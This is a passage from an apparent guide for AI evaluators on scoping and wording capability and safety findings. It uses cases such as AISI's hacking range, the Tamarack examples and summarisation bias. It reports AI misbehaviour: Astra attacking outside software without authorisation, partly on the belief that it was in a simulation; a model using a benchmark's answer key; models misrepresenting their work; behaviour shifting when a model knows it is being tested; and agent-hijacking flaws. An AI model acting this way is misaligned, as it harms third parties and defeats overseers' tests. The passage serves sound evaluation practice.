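The policy more than halved the rate for each GPT-5.6 model but barely changed Astra's. Astra's rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy and more than a third of it with the policy, so a report that compares the two models has to say whether the policy was included. The rates with the policy are the relevant ones for people using the default settings. A business that writes its own prompt and omits the policy may see rates closer to those without it.

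The same system card includes tests of whether models misrepresent their work to users, for example by claiming to have checked something they hadn't. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard developer prompt that its products include to prevent this behaviour. The rates therefore probably overstate how often ChatGPT users encounter it, but measuring by how much would require a run that includes the prompt.

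Some dangers exist only in the finished product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI tested the released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Attacks that combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent succeeded about half the time. The flaws were in software around the model, so a test of the weights alone would have missed them.

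### Hosting, precision and routing

Many companies can serve the same open-weight model under the same name. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. This rounding slightly changes the probability of each next token, and once the model picks a different token, the rest of its answer can diverge. Hosts may also use different prompt formats, output limits or sampling settings.

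*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether an endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as those of the original weights. In the summer of 2024, the test found differences in 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. That count is out of date because hosts change their software often, but the method is still useful. It detects a difference but doesn't show whether the endpoint is less capable or less safe. Chauvin and colleagues' newer log-probability method for detecting silent updates could be an inexpensive first check where both hosts provide token probabilities.

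To extend a finding from the original weights to a particular host, the evaluator should repeat the most important tests on that host and check whether the two sets of results differ by less than an equivalence margin.

Routing causes a different problem, because one product name can cover several models. Suppose the Tamarack chat product sends 60% of requests to Tamarack 3 Small, which completes a task 20% of the time, and the rest to Tamarack 3, which completes it 70% of the time. If the router chooses at random, users succeed 40% of the time on average. But someone who can select the larger model, or retry until the router picks it, has a 70% chance of success on each attempt that reaches it. The average is therefore suitable for describing ordinary use but too low for a claim about misuse. A safeguard can also act as a router, as in Fable 5.1, which hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

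### Two Astra models in a simulated company network

AISI's hardest hacking test, published on 1 December 2026, shows how many such differences one result can involve. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

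| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack, success was probably |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Easier |
| No security staff or AI system responded to alarms | Easier |
| One Windows protection for login credentials was off for technical reasons | Easier |
| A configuration mistake exposed internal systems at the start | Easier |
| The network had no old, neglected systems | Harder |
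| No human helped, and a better scaffold or budget might have improved results | Harder |

Because of the configuration mistake, the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) quotes AISI's statement that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

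GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. This bound accounts for chance variation between runs in this network, but not for any of the differences in the table.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre limited the finding well. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that it is not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so companies have no reason to dismiss the result. A suitable conclusion would be:

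> With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of our simulated company's research systems in all 12 runs, starting with access to some internal systems but no login credentials. No security staff were defending the network. We did not test whether the model could get in from outside.

### AISI's earlier test of Astra's behaviour

Zero Energy measured whether the models could complete an attack that AISI had asked for. An earlier AISI test measured how often models attacked targets that nobody had authorised. AISI ran that test after agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, an episode described in its *Incident Report*. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some filters disabled.

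The new test replaced the real internet with a simulation in which another AI model played the part of the outside world. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They tested whether the models would carry out a supply-chain attack, here an attempt to tamper with open-source software maintained by people outside the exercise. AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios five times with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

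On 28 September, AISI reported that pre-release Astra had completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the same figures.

The system card that OpenAI had published on 3 September gives much lower numbers from AISI's work on the same model.

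| Instructions to Astra | System card | AISI's later report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) | 29.2% of runs |
| Standard, ten most provocative scenarios only | Not given | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Explicitly stricter about scope | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 4 of 49 (8.2%), on the same ten scenarios |

The rise from 12.0% to 29.2% is too large to be due to chance. Souly and colleagues explain that the system card's figures came from early versions of the test, which had problems with models recognising the simulation. They then made the test more realistic by giving the model playing the outside world better tools, instructing it to correct its mistakes, and allowing it more turns to do so.

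The changed simulation is therefore the only documented cause. Neither AISI nor OpenAI mentions a change of checkpoint. Differences in scoring could also have contributed, because AISI sorted the runs into stages of attack after the test, and OpenAI doesn't define exactly which actions counted towards the 60. AISI could check this by rescoring the old transcripts under the new rules. If about 60 runs still counted, scoring would not explain the rise.

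AISI chose the ten scenarios in the last row of the table because they most often led to attacks by Astra in early testing, which may explain the apparent twentyfold increase. If the other 90 scenarios had produced no attacks under the stricter instructions, the overall rate would have been about 4 in 500, or 0.8%, close to the system card's figure. The wording of the added instruction also differed between the two versions.

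### What the Astra figures mean for users

The 29.2% rate at which Astra attacked outside software comes from AISI's test and is not a user's chance of seeing such an attack. AISI designed its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, used the highest reasoning setting and turned off classifiers that would probably have blocked much of it. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools in the released product. Nobody has published results from the same test with these protections on, so their effect on the rate is unknown.

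The comparison with Sol also depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted, forbidden target during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the third test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models produce a new ending. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. OpenAI concluded that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". That conclusion fits OpenAI's own tests but not AISI's. Anyone summarizing all three results would have to state which model did better on which kind of task.

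The coding simulation resembles everyday use most closely, but OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company. AISI's result matters most to organisations that leave Astra unattended on long, difficult security work, particularly if they have access with looser safeguards. Astra has this tendency under pressure, and clear instructions reduced it sharply but did not remove it, so these organisations should also restrict the agent's network access and monitor what it does.

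### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that someone is testing it. If this changes its behaviour, the test result may not hold in deployment even when the prompt, tools and safeguards are identical.

A model's reasoning sometimes includes a statement that it is probably being tested, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of both. Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and Apollo Research provided more direct evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. When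 they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators measure the effect. For a given behaviour, let *P*ₜ be its average rate in test-like conditions and *P*d its average rate in conditions that resemble deployment, with the same tasks and scoring. The Evaluation Differential is

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*d

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence puts the ED at about −20 points, the deployment rate is about 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test. To compare behaviours, they also divide the ED by the typical spread of individual scores, which here gives about −0.6, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

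An overall average cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and deployment-like runs. If an evaluation contains equal numbers of both, a model that misbehaves in every test-like run and no deployment-like run has the same average as a model that misbehaves in half of each. The problem is more basic in many published evaluations, which contain no deployment-like runs.

The proposal sorts claims by how well they survive a difference of this kind.

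| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The claim still holds | "Astra completed an attack in a simulation" |
| ED-degraded | The rate in deployment is less certain | An average rate of flattery, when the phrasing of a message changes it considerably |
| ED-inverted | The model passes in tests but fails in deployment | The scheming example above |
| ED-undetermined | Nobody can estimate the difference | A rate from an exercise that has no real-world equivalent |

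As the second example shows, the difference needn't come from awareness. In the notation used here, the ED compares *p*(*w*, *s*) across two groups of setups, whatever causes the difference. An evaluator can therefore restrict a claim without first settling what the model "knows", which is a strength of the proposal.

The hard part is obtaining *P*d, because a simulation of deployment is still a test and the model may recognise it. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original employee traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol without the tasks where either model had shown such signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can't remove runs where a model recognised the test without saying so.

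Even the direction of the ED is unknown for AISI's 29.2%. Astra often reasoned that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes justified attacking on that basis. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the test overstates the danger. The rate rose after AISI made the simulation more realistic, which is evidence against that explanation, but the evidence is weak because AISI changed several things at once.

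Astra was also unreliable at judging what was real. In one run, it decided that a 64-character string was fake because it counted only 63 characters. According to OpenAI, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before earlier incidents. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake could therefore still do harm.

Apollo Research was suitably cautious about its results on Astra, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, but it voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

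### Users, and a trial with novices

The people who use a model are also part of its setup. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. Agents often got different results when researchers repeated a task under identical conditions, and a harmless rewording of the request could make them fail. An evaluator who writes one prompt per task and runs it once measures neither kind of variation.

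Agents with the same average accuracy can also differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent with a 70% score always fails the same 30% of tasks, its owner can learn to give those tasks to people. If it instead has a 70% chance of success on every task, its owner can't tell which attempts will fail. The Princeton researchers recommend that reports state whether a claim concerns fully autonomous use or use with a person checking the work. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be adequate with a checker but unacceptable without one.

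The most direct way to learn what a model adds for users is to run an experiment with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps needed to build a virus from genetic material.

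In the trial, 5.2% of participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an important benefit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which would roughly double the completion rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, its estimated success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

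These results measure whether a novice can turn a model's advice into working laboratory practice, which a benchmark can't measure. They don't show what an expert could do with the same models, or what a novice could do with models released in 2026. Hong and colleagues put both limits in their title. The claim "AI does not help people make viruses" omits both limits and treats a trial that found no significant difference as proof that there is none.

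## Wording the conclusion and its uncertainty

Many people who rely on a capability report will read only its conclusion, its abstract or a headline about it. The limits of a finding therefore have to appear in the conclusion and abstract as well as in the methods section. Hong and colleagues' trial states its limits in the title.

### Five steps to a conclusion

Suppose Tamarack's evaluator is writing on 20 May, before the release. The 4 May checkpoint correctly answered 52% of 1,100 questions about laboratory work, and the developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more. The evaluator can build the conclusion in five steps.

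| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Name the version and the setup | "We tested the Tamarack 3 checkpoint of 4 May on 1,100 laboratory questions, with filters off and reasoning at the highest level." |
| Give the result with its interval | "The checkpoint scored 52% (95% interval 49% to 55%), below the 60% threshold." |
| State any extension in its own sentence | "We expect the released version to score about 53% (95% interval 46% to 60%)." |
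| Give the grounds and the confidence | "This forecast uses the changes between checkpoint and release in the developer's earlier models. We have moderate confidence in it, because we do not know what the remaining training will cover." |
| Say what would overturn it | "If the released version scores 60% or more on these questions, our expectation that it will stay below the threshold was wrong." |

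If the result and the extension are in separate sentences, an error in the extension doesn't make the sentence about the result false. For example, if the release scores 61%, the forecast of a score below the threshold was wrong, but the sentence about the checkpoint is still true. The past tense also helps, because "scores" would suggest a lasting property of Tamarack 3 rather than a result from May. An evaluator with no grounds for an extension can leave out the third and fourth steps and say that the release is untested.

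When several kinds of evidence support a conclusion, the evaluator should say which mattered most. For full credit, criterion 6(i) of STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires developers to explain how much each evaluation contributed. In the standard's sample answer, a study of novices is the primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark is supporting evidence. If the benchmark later turns out to be faulty, readers can tell that the conclusion probably still holds.

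### Sampling error and carry-over

In the Tamarack example, the checkpoint's interval covers sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using these 1,100 questions rather than another set like them. The release's interval also covers uncertainty about how much the released version will differ from the checkpoint.

The checkpoint's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so its 95% interval is 52 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or 52 ± 2.9. Suppose the developer's past releases scored 1 point higher than their checkpoints on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The forecast for the release is then 52 + 1 = 53. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the interval is

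53 ± 1.96 × √(1.5² + 3²) = 53 ± 6.6

That calculation treats the 3 points as exactly known. If they come from only five past pairs of checkpoint and release, both the average change and its spread are uncertain. With *k* pairs, the usual correction multiplies the 3² by (1 + 1/*k*) and replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the *t* distribution, which for five pairs is 2.78. The interval becomes

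53 ± 2.78 × √(1.5² + 3² × 1.2) = 53 ± 10

This is slightly cautious, because it applies the larger multiplier to the sampling error as well. A more refined approximation gives about ± 9.

| Forecast or estimate | 1,100 questions | 4,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 52 ± 2.9 | 52 ± 1.5 |
| Release, spread of past changes known | 53 ± 6.6 | 53 ± 6.1 |
| Release, ten past pairs | 53 ± 7.9 | 53 ± 7.3 |
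| Release, five past pairs | 53 ± 10 | 53 ± 9.4 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the checkpoint's interval but barely narrows the forecast for the release, because most of the uncertainty in that forecast is about how the score changes between checkpoint and release. An evaluator with five pairs of checkpoint and release scores would gain more from finding five more pairs than from writing 3,300 new questions. Developers have these pairs in their records and could publish the differences without revealing any test questions.

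If an evaluator reports only "52 ± 2.9" for "Tamarack 3", the interval is less than half as wide as it should be for the released model. McCaslin and colleagues require an interval or a similar measure for every score (criterion 4(ii)), and their sample answer gives 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) from ten runs of the invented Apex 2.7-post. That interval needs no allowance for differences between the tested checkpoint and the public release because the two were identical. The same interval for the earlier checkpoint, Apex 2.7-pre, would meet the criterion but understate the uncertainty about the released model.

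The evaluator should also check whether the standard deviation of 3 was calculated from raw scores. If so, it already includes their sampling error, and adding the checkpoint's error again makes the interval a little too wide. A more serious problem is that past pairs may not resemble the present one. Evaluators using the spread from routine releases would not have anticipated the fall in o3's ARC-AGI-1 score between its preview and its release.

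### When there are no past pairs

A new developer has no past releases, and an established one may refuse to share its figures. With only two pairs, the calculation above would give an interval of about ± 50 points, which is too wide to be much use. In all these cases the evaluator should not print an interval for the release, because readers could mistake a guessed width for a measured one.

The evaluator can still say how large a change would alter the conclusion:

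> The checkpoint of 4 May scored 52% (95% interval 49% to 55%). We have no data on how much this developer's models change between checkpoint and release, so we give no interval for the released version. The developer says the later training covers tone and formatting. That training would have to add about 8 points for the release to reach the 60% threshold. We think a gain that large is unlikely, but we have low confidence in this judgement until someone tests the release.

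A reader who knows more about the later training can replace the evaluator's judgement with a better one. Evaluators can also use the spread from a different developer's models, as long as they name those models and state the assumption that the tested developer's models change by similar amounts.

### Likelihood and confidence

In that example, "unlikely" describes the release and "low confidence" describes the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, also separates the two, using one set of words for the probability of an outcome and another, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, for the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for intelligence analysis, calls for both the likelihood of an event and the analysts' confidence in the basis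 for that judgement, but forbids putting them in the same sentence because readers might confuse them.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC); almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC); roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
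| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC); almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

METR judged that Mythos 5.1 was "likely unable" to automate frontier research fully and reliably. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% on the IPCC's scale, but 55% to 80% on the ICD 203 scale. Evaluators who use such words should therefore give the percentages beside them at least once.

For Tamarack, the forecast of 53 ± 6.6 implies a 2% chance that the release will score 60% or more. Accounting for having only five past pairs raises the chance to about 6%, which changes the judgement on the ICD 203 scale from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely". The likelihood already reflects the number of pairs, but doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as whether the developer has changed its training methods, belong in the statement of confidence. The evaluator could write: "It is very unlikely (about 6%) that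 the release will reach the threshold. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, because the five earlier models had similar post-training."

Confidence in an estimate is separate from the likelihood it states. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is about 50%. An evaluator can judge a claim about a model "very likely" but have low confidence in that judgment, for instance when the only evidence is the developer's brief description of the model's training. Readers will react differently to the two estimates, since more testing could change the one for the model but not the one for the coin.

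### Saying what would overturn the conclusion

STREAM's criterion 6(ii) covers the last of the five steps. At a minimum, a developer must state what evaluation results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this interpretation before testing, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues want to stop developers from moving a threshold after seeing the scores. A developer may still change its interpretation later if it says so.

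In the standard's example, the developer of Apex 2.7 sent its conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. It would have raised the model's risk tier if at least three of these five had been met:

- a score above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices who used the model
- a success rate of at least 40% for testers trying to get past the safeguards
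- a "major" increase in threat level in at least four internal scenarios
- a majority of the expert panel in favour of stronger safeguards

These conditions are specific enough for an outsider to check. But they aren't tied to a particular version, so they could overturn a conclusion about Apex's capability without testing whether that conclusion carries over to another version. An evaluator who extends a finding should add a condition that would overturn the extension. For the Tamarack forecast, this could be the release scoring 60% or more, or news that the later training included laboratory biology.

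The condition also has to be realistically possible. "We would reconsider if the release scored 95%" technically meets the criterion, but the forecast makes that score so unlikely that the conclusion is not at risk.

None of the three spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined met criterion 6(ii), even in part. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither report explained what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI's more recent majority rule for the Critical level in biology is the kind of explanation they lacked.

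Developers can reasonably object that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce this judgement to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, without committing to act on those results automatically. They also warn that three reports may not represent the industry, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

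### Four rewritten conclusions

The conclusions below extend findings about the web-server exploit or Tamarack's refusals, each in a different way. The percentages for likelihood words follow ICD 203.

**"Tamarack 3 can write working exploits."** The evaluator has tested only the May checkpoint, which succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

> With filters off, the Tamarack 3 checkpoint of 4 May wrote a working exploit for the web-server flaw in 7 of 10 attempts (95% interval 35% to 93%). It is very likely (80% to 95%) that the version released on 1 June can do the same. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because the developer reports no cybersecurity training after the 4 May checkpoint, but we have not tested the release. We would change our view if the release failed ten times in a row in the same setup.

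Ten failures in a row is a reasonable condition here. Even if the release succeeded only 35% of the time, the lower bound of the checkpoint's interval, it would fail all ten attempts in only about 1% of such tests.

**"Tamarack refuses dangerous requests."** The evaluator tested the June version and knows that the developer changed the refusal training for version 3.1.

> The June version of Tamarack 3 refused 285 of 300 dangerous requests (95%, interval 92% to 97%). We make no claim about version 3.1, because the developer changed its refusal training, or about copies that customers have fine-tuned. We would withdraw the finding if a repeat of the test on the June version gave a refusal rate below 90%.

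This conclusion does not extend the finding beyond what was tested, and the reason for not extending it is useful information. The validity clause can add the test dates and the expiry date.

**"Tamarack 3 models can write working exploits."** The family has three sizes, and the evaluator tested two of them.

> Tamarack 3 wrote the exploit in 6 of 10 attempts and Tamarack 3 Small in none of 10. Small's true success rate in this setup could still be as high as 26%. We did not test Tamarack 3 Mini, but we think it is unlikely (20% to 45%) to be able to write the exploit, because it scores below Small on public coding tests. We have low confidence in this judgment because those tests do not measure exploit writing, and one working exploit from Mini would overturn it.

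**"Tamarack users can now generate exploits."** The weights can write the exploit, but most users have the chat product, with its filters on.

> Our testers obtained the exploit from the Tamarack chat product in 1 of 200 attempts (95% interval 0.01% to 2.8%). A persistent user could likely (55% to 80%) obtain it within 200 attempts. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on one success and we do not know whether the developer suspends accounts after repeated blocks. If the developer does, our estimate is too high.

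At a success rate of 1 in 200, a user who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, which is the basis for the word "likely". Confidence is low partly because the interval around the rate is wide.

The abstract and headline should keep the version and the setup even when they leave out the interval.

| Extension | Sentence for the abstract | Headline |
|---|---|---|
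| To the release | "A May checkpoint of Tamarack 3 wrote a working web-server exploit in 7 of 10 attempts, and we expect that the untested June release can too." | "Pre-release Tamarack 3 wrote a working exploit in tests" |
| To later versions | "The June version of Tamarack 3 refused 285 of 300 dangerous requests; we have not tested version 3.1." | "June version of Tamarack 3 refused 95% of dangerous requests" |
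| To the family | "Tamarack 3 wrote the exploit in 6 of 10 attempts and Tamarack 3 Small in none; we did not test Mini." | "Larger of two Tamarack 3 models tested wrote an exploit" |
| To a deployment | "Testers obtained the exploit from the Tamarack chat product in 1 of 200 attempts." | "Tamarack's chat product gave testers an exploit once in 200 attempts" |

A conclusion about Tamarack 4 can follow the same pattern, with a date by which readers can check it.

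### Why readers remember the broad version

Psychologists face the same problem when they test a few dozen students and write about "people". In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) observed that few papers identify the population they are about and even fewer justify the choice, so readers are left to assume the broadest one. They proposed that every paper reporting new research include a statement identifying and justifying its target populations, whether of people, situations or stimuli. For a capability report, the equivalents are models, setups and tasks.

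*Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, also asks authors to discuss whether and how they expect findings to vary with the characteristics of the sample. An evaluator can do the same for the characteristics of a checkpoint. "We expect a higher score from a version with more cybersecurity training" is more useful than "Results may not generalise", which is true of every evaluation.

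Stating the scope in advance also helps settle later disagreements. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2018) argues that people often can't determine after the fact whether a new study repeated the old one closely enough to count against it. If another laboratory tests Tamarack 3.1 and gets no exploits, its result contradicts "Tamarack can write exploits" but not a conclusion limited to the June version.

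In *Generic language in scientific communication*, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) searched 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016 for generics, which are broad statements without "all", "most" or "some". They found at least one in 89% of the articles. Articles with larger samples were no more likely to contain generics, so readers can't treat a broad sentence as a sign of broad evidence. Maureen Callanan, quoted by UC Santa Cruz (2019), contrasted what "the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "what 5-year-olds do". An evaluator faces the same choice between "the May checkpoint wrote" and "Tamarack writes".

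Generic wording was more common in shorter formats. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that 16% of the sentences in abstracts were generic, compared with 40% in the shorter highlights that some journals print. In three experiments with 1,578 readers, generic wording also made findings seem more important. Authors who want attention therefore have an incentive to drop their qualifiers.

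Careful wording may reduce credibility less than authors fear. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce"), in the past tense ("statins reduced") or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated the conclusions on five-point scales.

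| Wording, compared with a generic | How broadly it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.36 points lower | 0.05 points higher |
| Hedged | 0.30 points lower | 0.14 points lower |

These averages also include 100 sets of answers from two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The past tense increased credibility very slightly. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so an expert evaluator may write "Tamarack 3 writes exploits" with a limited meaning in mind and not realise that other readers will take it more broadly.

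When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant result, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose the plain generic. Many also disliked "might", and one complained that nobody needs a study to say that something might be true. This supports giving a probability where an evaluator would otherwise write "may" or "could". The conclusions came from psychology and medicine, so the figures may not hold for reports on AI.

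### Summaries written by language models

Many people will read only a language model's summary of a report. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. The table gives the number of generalised conclusions for 100 medical abstracts.

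| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the study, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. In a separate comparison on 100 full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries by human experts.

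Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict definition of a broadened claim. They counted even a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many readers would hardly notice. They also did not check whether the broader claims were true. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. But some of the changes were large. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug, dulaglutide, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

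That abstract stated its limits in the same sentence as its result, so putting them together doesn't guarantee that a summary will keep the limits. Making the version the subject of the sentence ("The May checkpoint wrote") probably still helps, because a summariser can delete a trailing clause more easily than it can replace the subject. Before publishing, an evaluator can ask several current models to summarise the draft and see which limits disappear. The report can also include a short summary and a suggested headline for journalists to copy.

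Risk labels can have the same effect as headlines. Samadi's essay on AI safety documents, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026), examines how OpenAI reported GPT-4o's ability to persuade people. The company scored the model "Medium" for persuasion, although its voice results were low-risk and its text results only "marginally" crossed into medium. Samadi suggests that people repeat the label more readily than the qualification. OpenAI could have fitted "Medium for text, by a narrow margin; low for voice" on the same line.

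### Are narrow conclusions any use?

Critics complain that developers' reports conclude more than the published evidence supports. Samadi asks developers to show what they tested, what comparison they made, what threshold rule they used and what uncertainty remains, so that readers can retrace the reasoning.

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison. These results don't show that Google DeepMind's view of the risk was wrong, because doing well on such questions doesn't prove that a model can help someone build a weapon. But readers of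 the report could not have judged from the scores alone how strong the model was.

The opposite complaint is that conclusions limited to one checkpoint are no use to anyone making a decision. Customers can't buy the May checkpoint of Tamarack, and a regulator has to decide about the June release.

We can test both complaints on the laboratory score. Suppose a regulator will allow the release only if the chance of scoring 60% or more is at most 5%.

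| What the evaluator writes | What the regulator would conclude |
|---|---|
| "The May checkpoint scored 52% ± 2.9." | Nothing about the release, or, if the regulator applies the interval to it anyway, that the chance is almost zero |
| "Tamarack 3 is below the threshold." | That the question is settled |
| "The release will probably score 53% ± 6.6, based on a well-established record of past changes." | The chance is about 2%, so the release may go ahead |
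| "The release will probably score 53% ± 10, based on five past pairs." | The chance is about 6%, so the developer should test the release first |

The sentence limited to the checkpoint is accurate, but the regulator can't act on it without extending it. The broad sentence gives an answer but hides that the decision depends on the number of past pairs. The complaint about narrow conclusions is therefore a good reason to extend the result, but not to merge the extension with it. Keeping the two separate takes the evaluator two or three sentences.

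A finding about a tested checkpoint can be enough to justify an easy precaution, but relaxing a safeguard requires more evidence. For example, a company that can fix the web-server flaw in an afternoon gains little from knowing whether the June release succeeds in 40% or 70% of attempts.

Critics can also ask for too many caveats. If an evaluator gives 20 limitations equal prominence, a reader can't tell that the number of past pairs could reverse the decision while the choice of reasoning setting probably couldn't. In the conclusion, the evaluator should include only the caveats that could change what a reader does, and state which way each could shift the finding and, where possible, by how much. The others can go in the record of the test.
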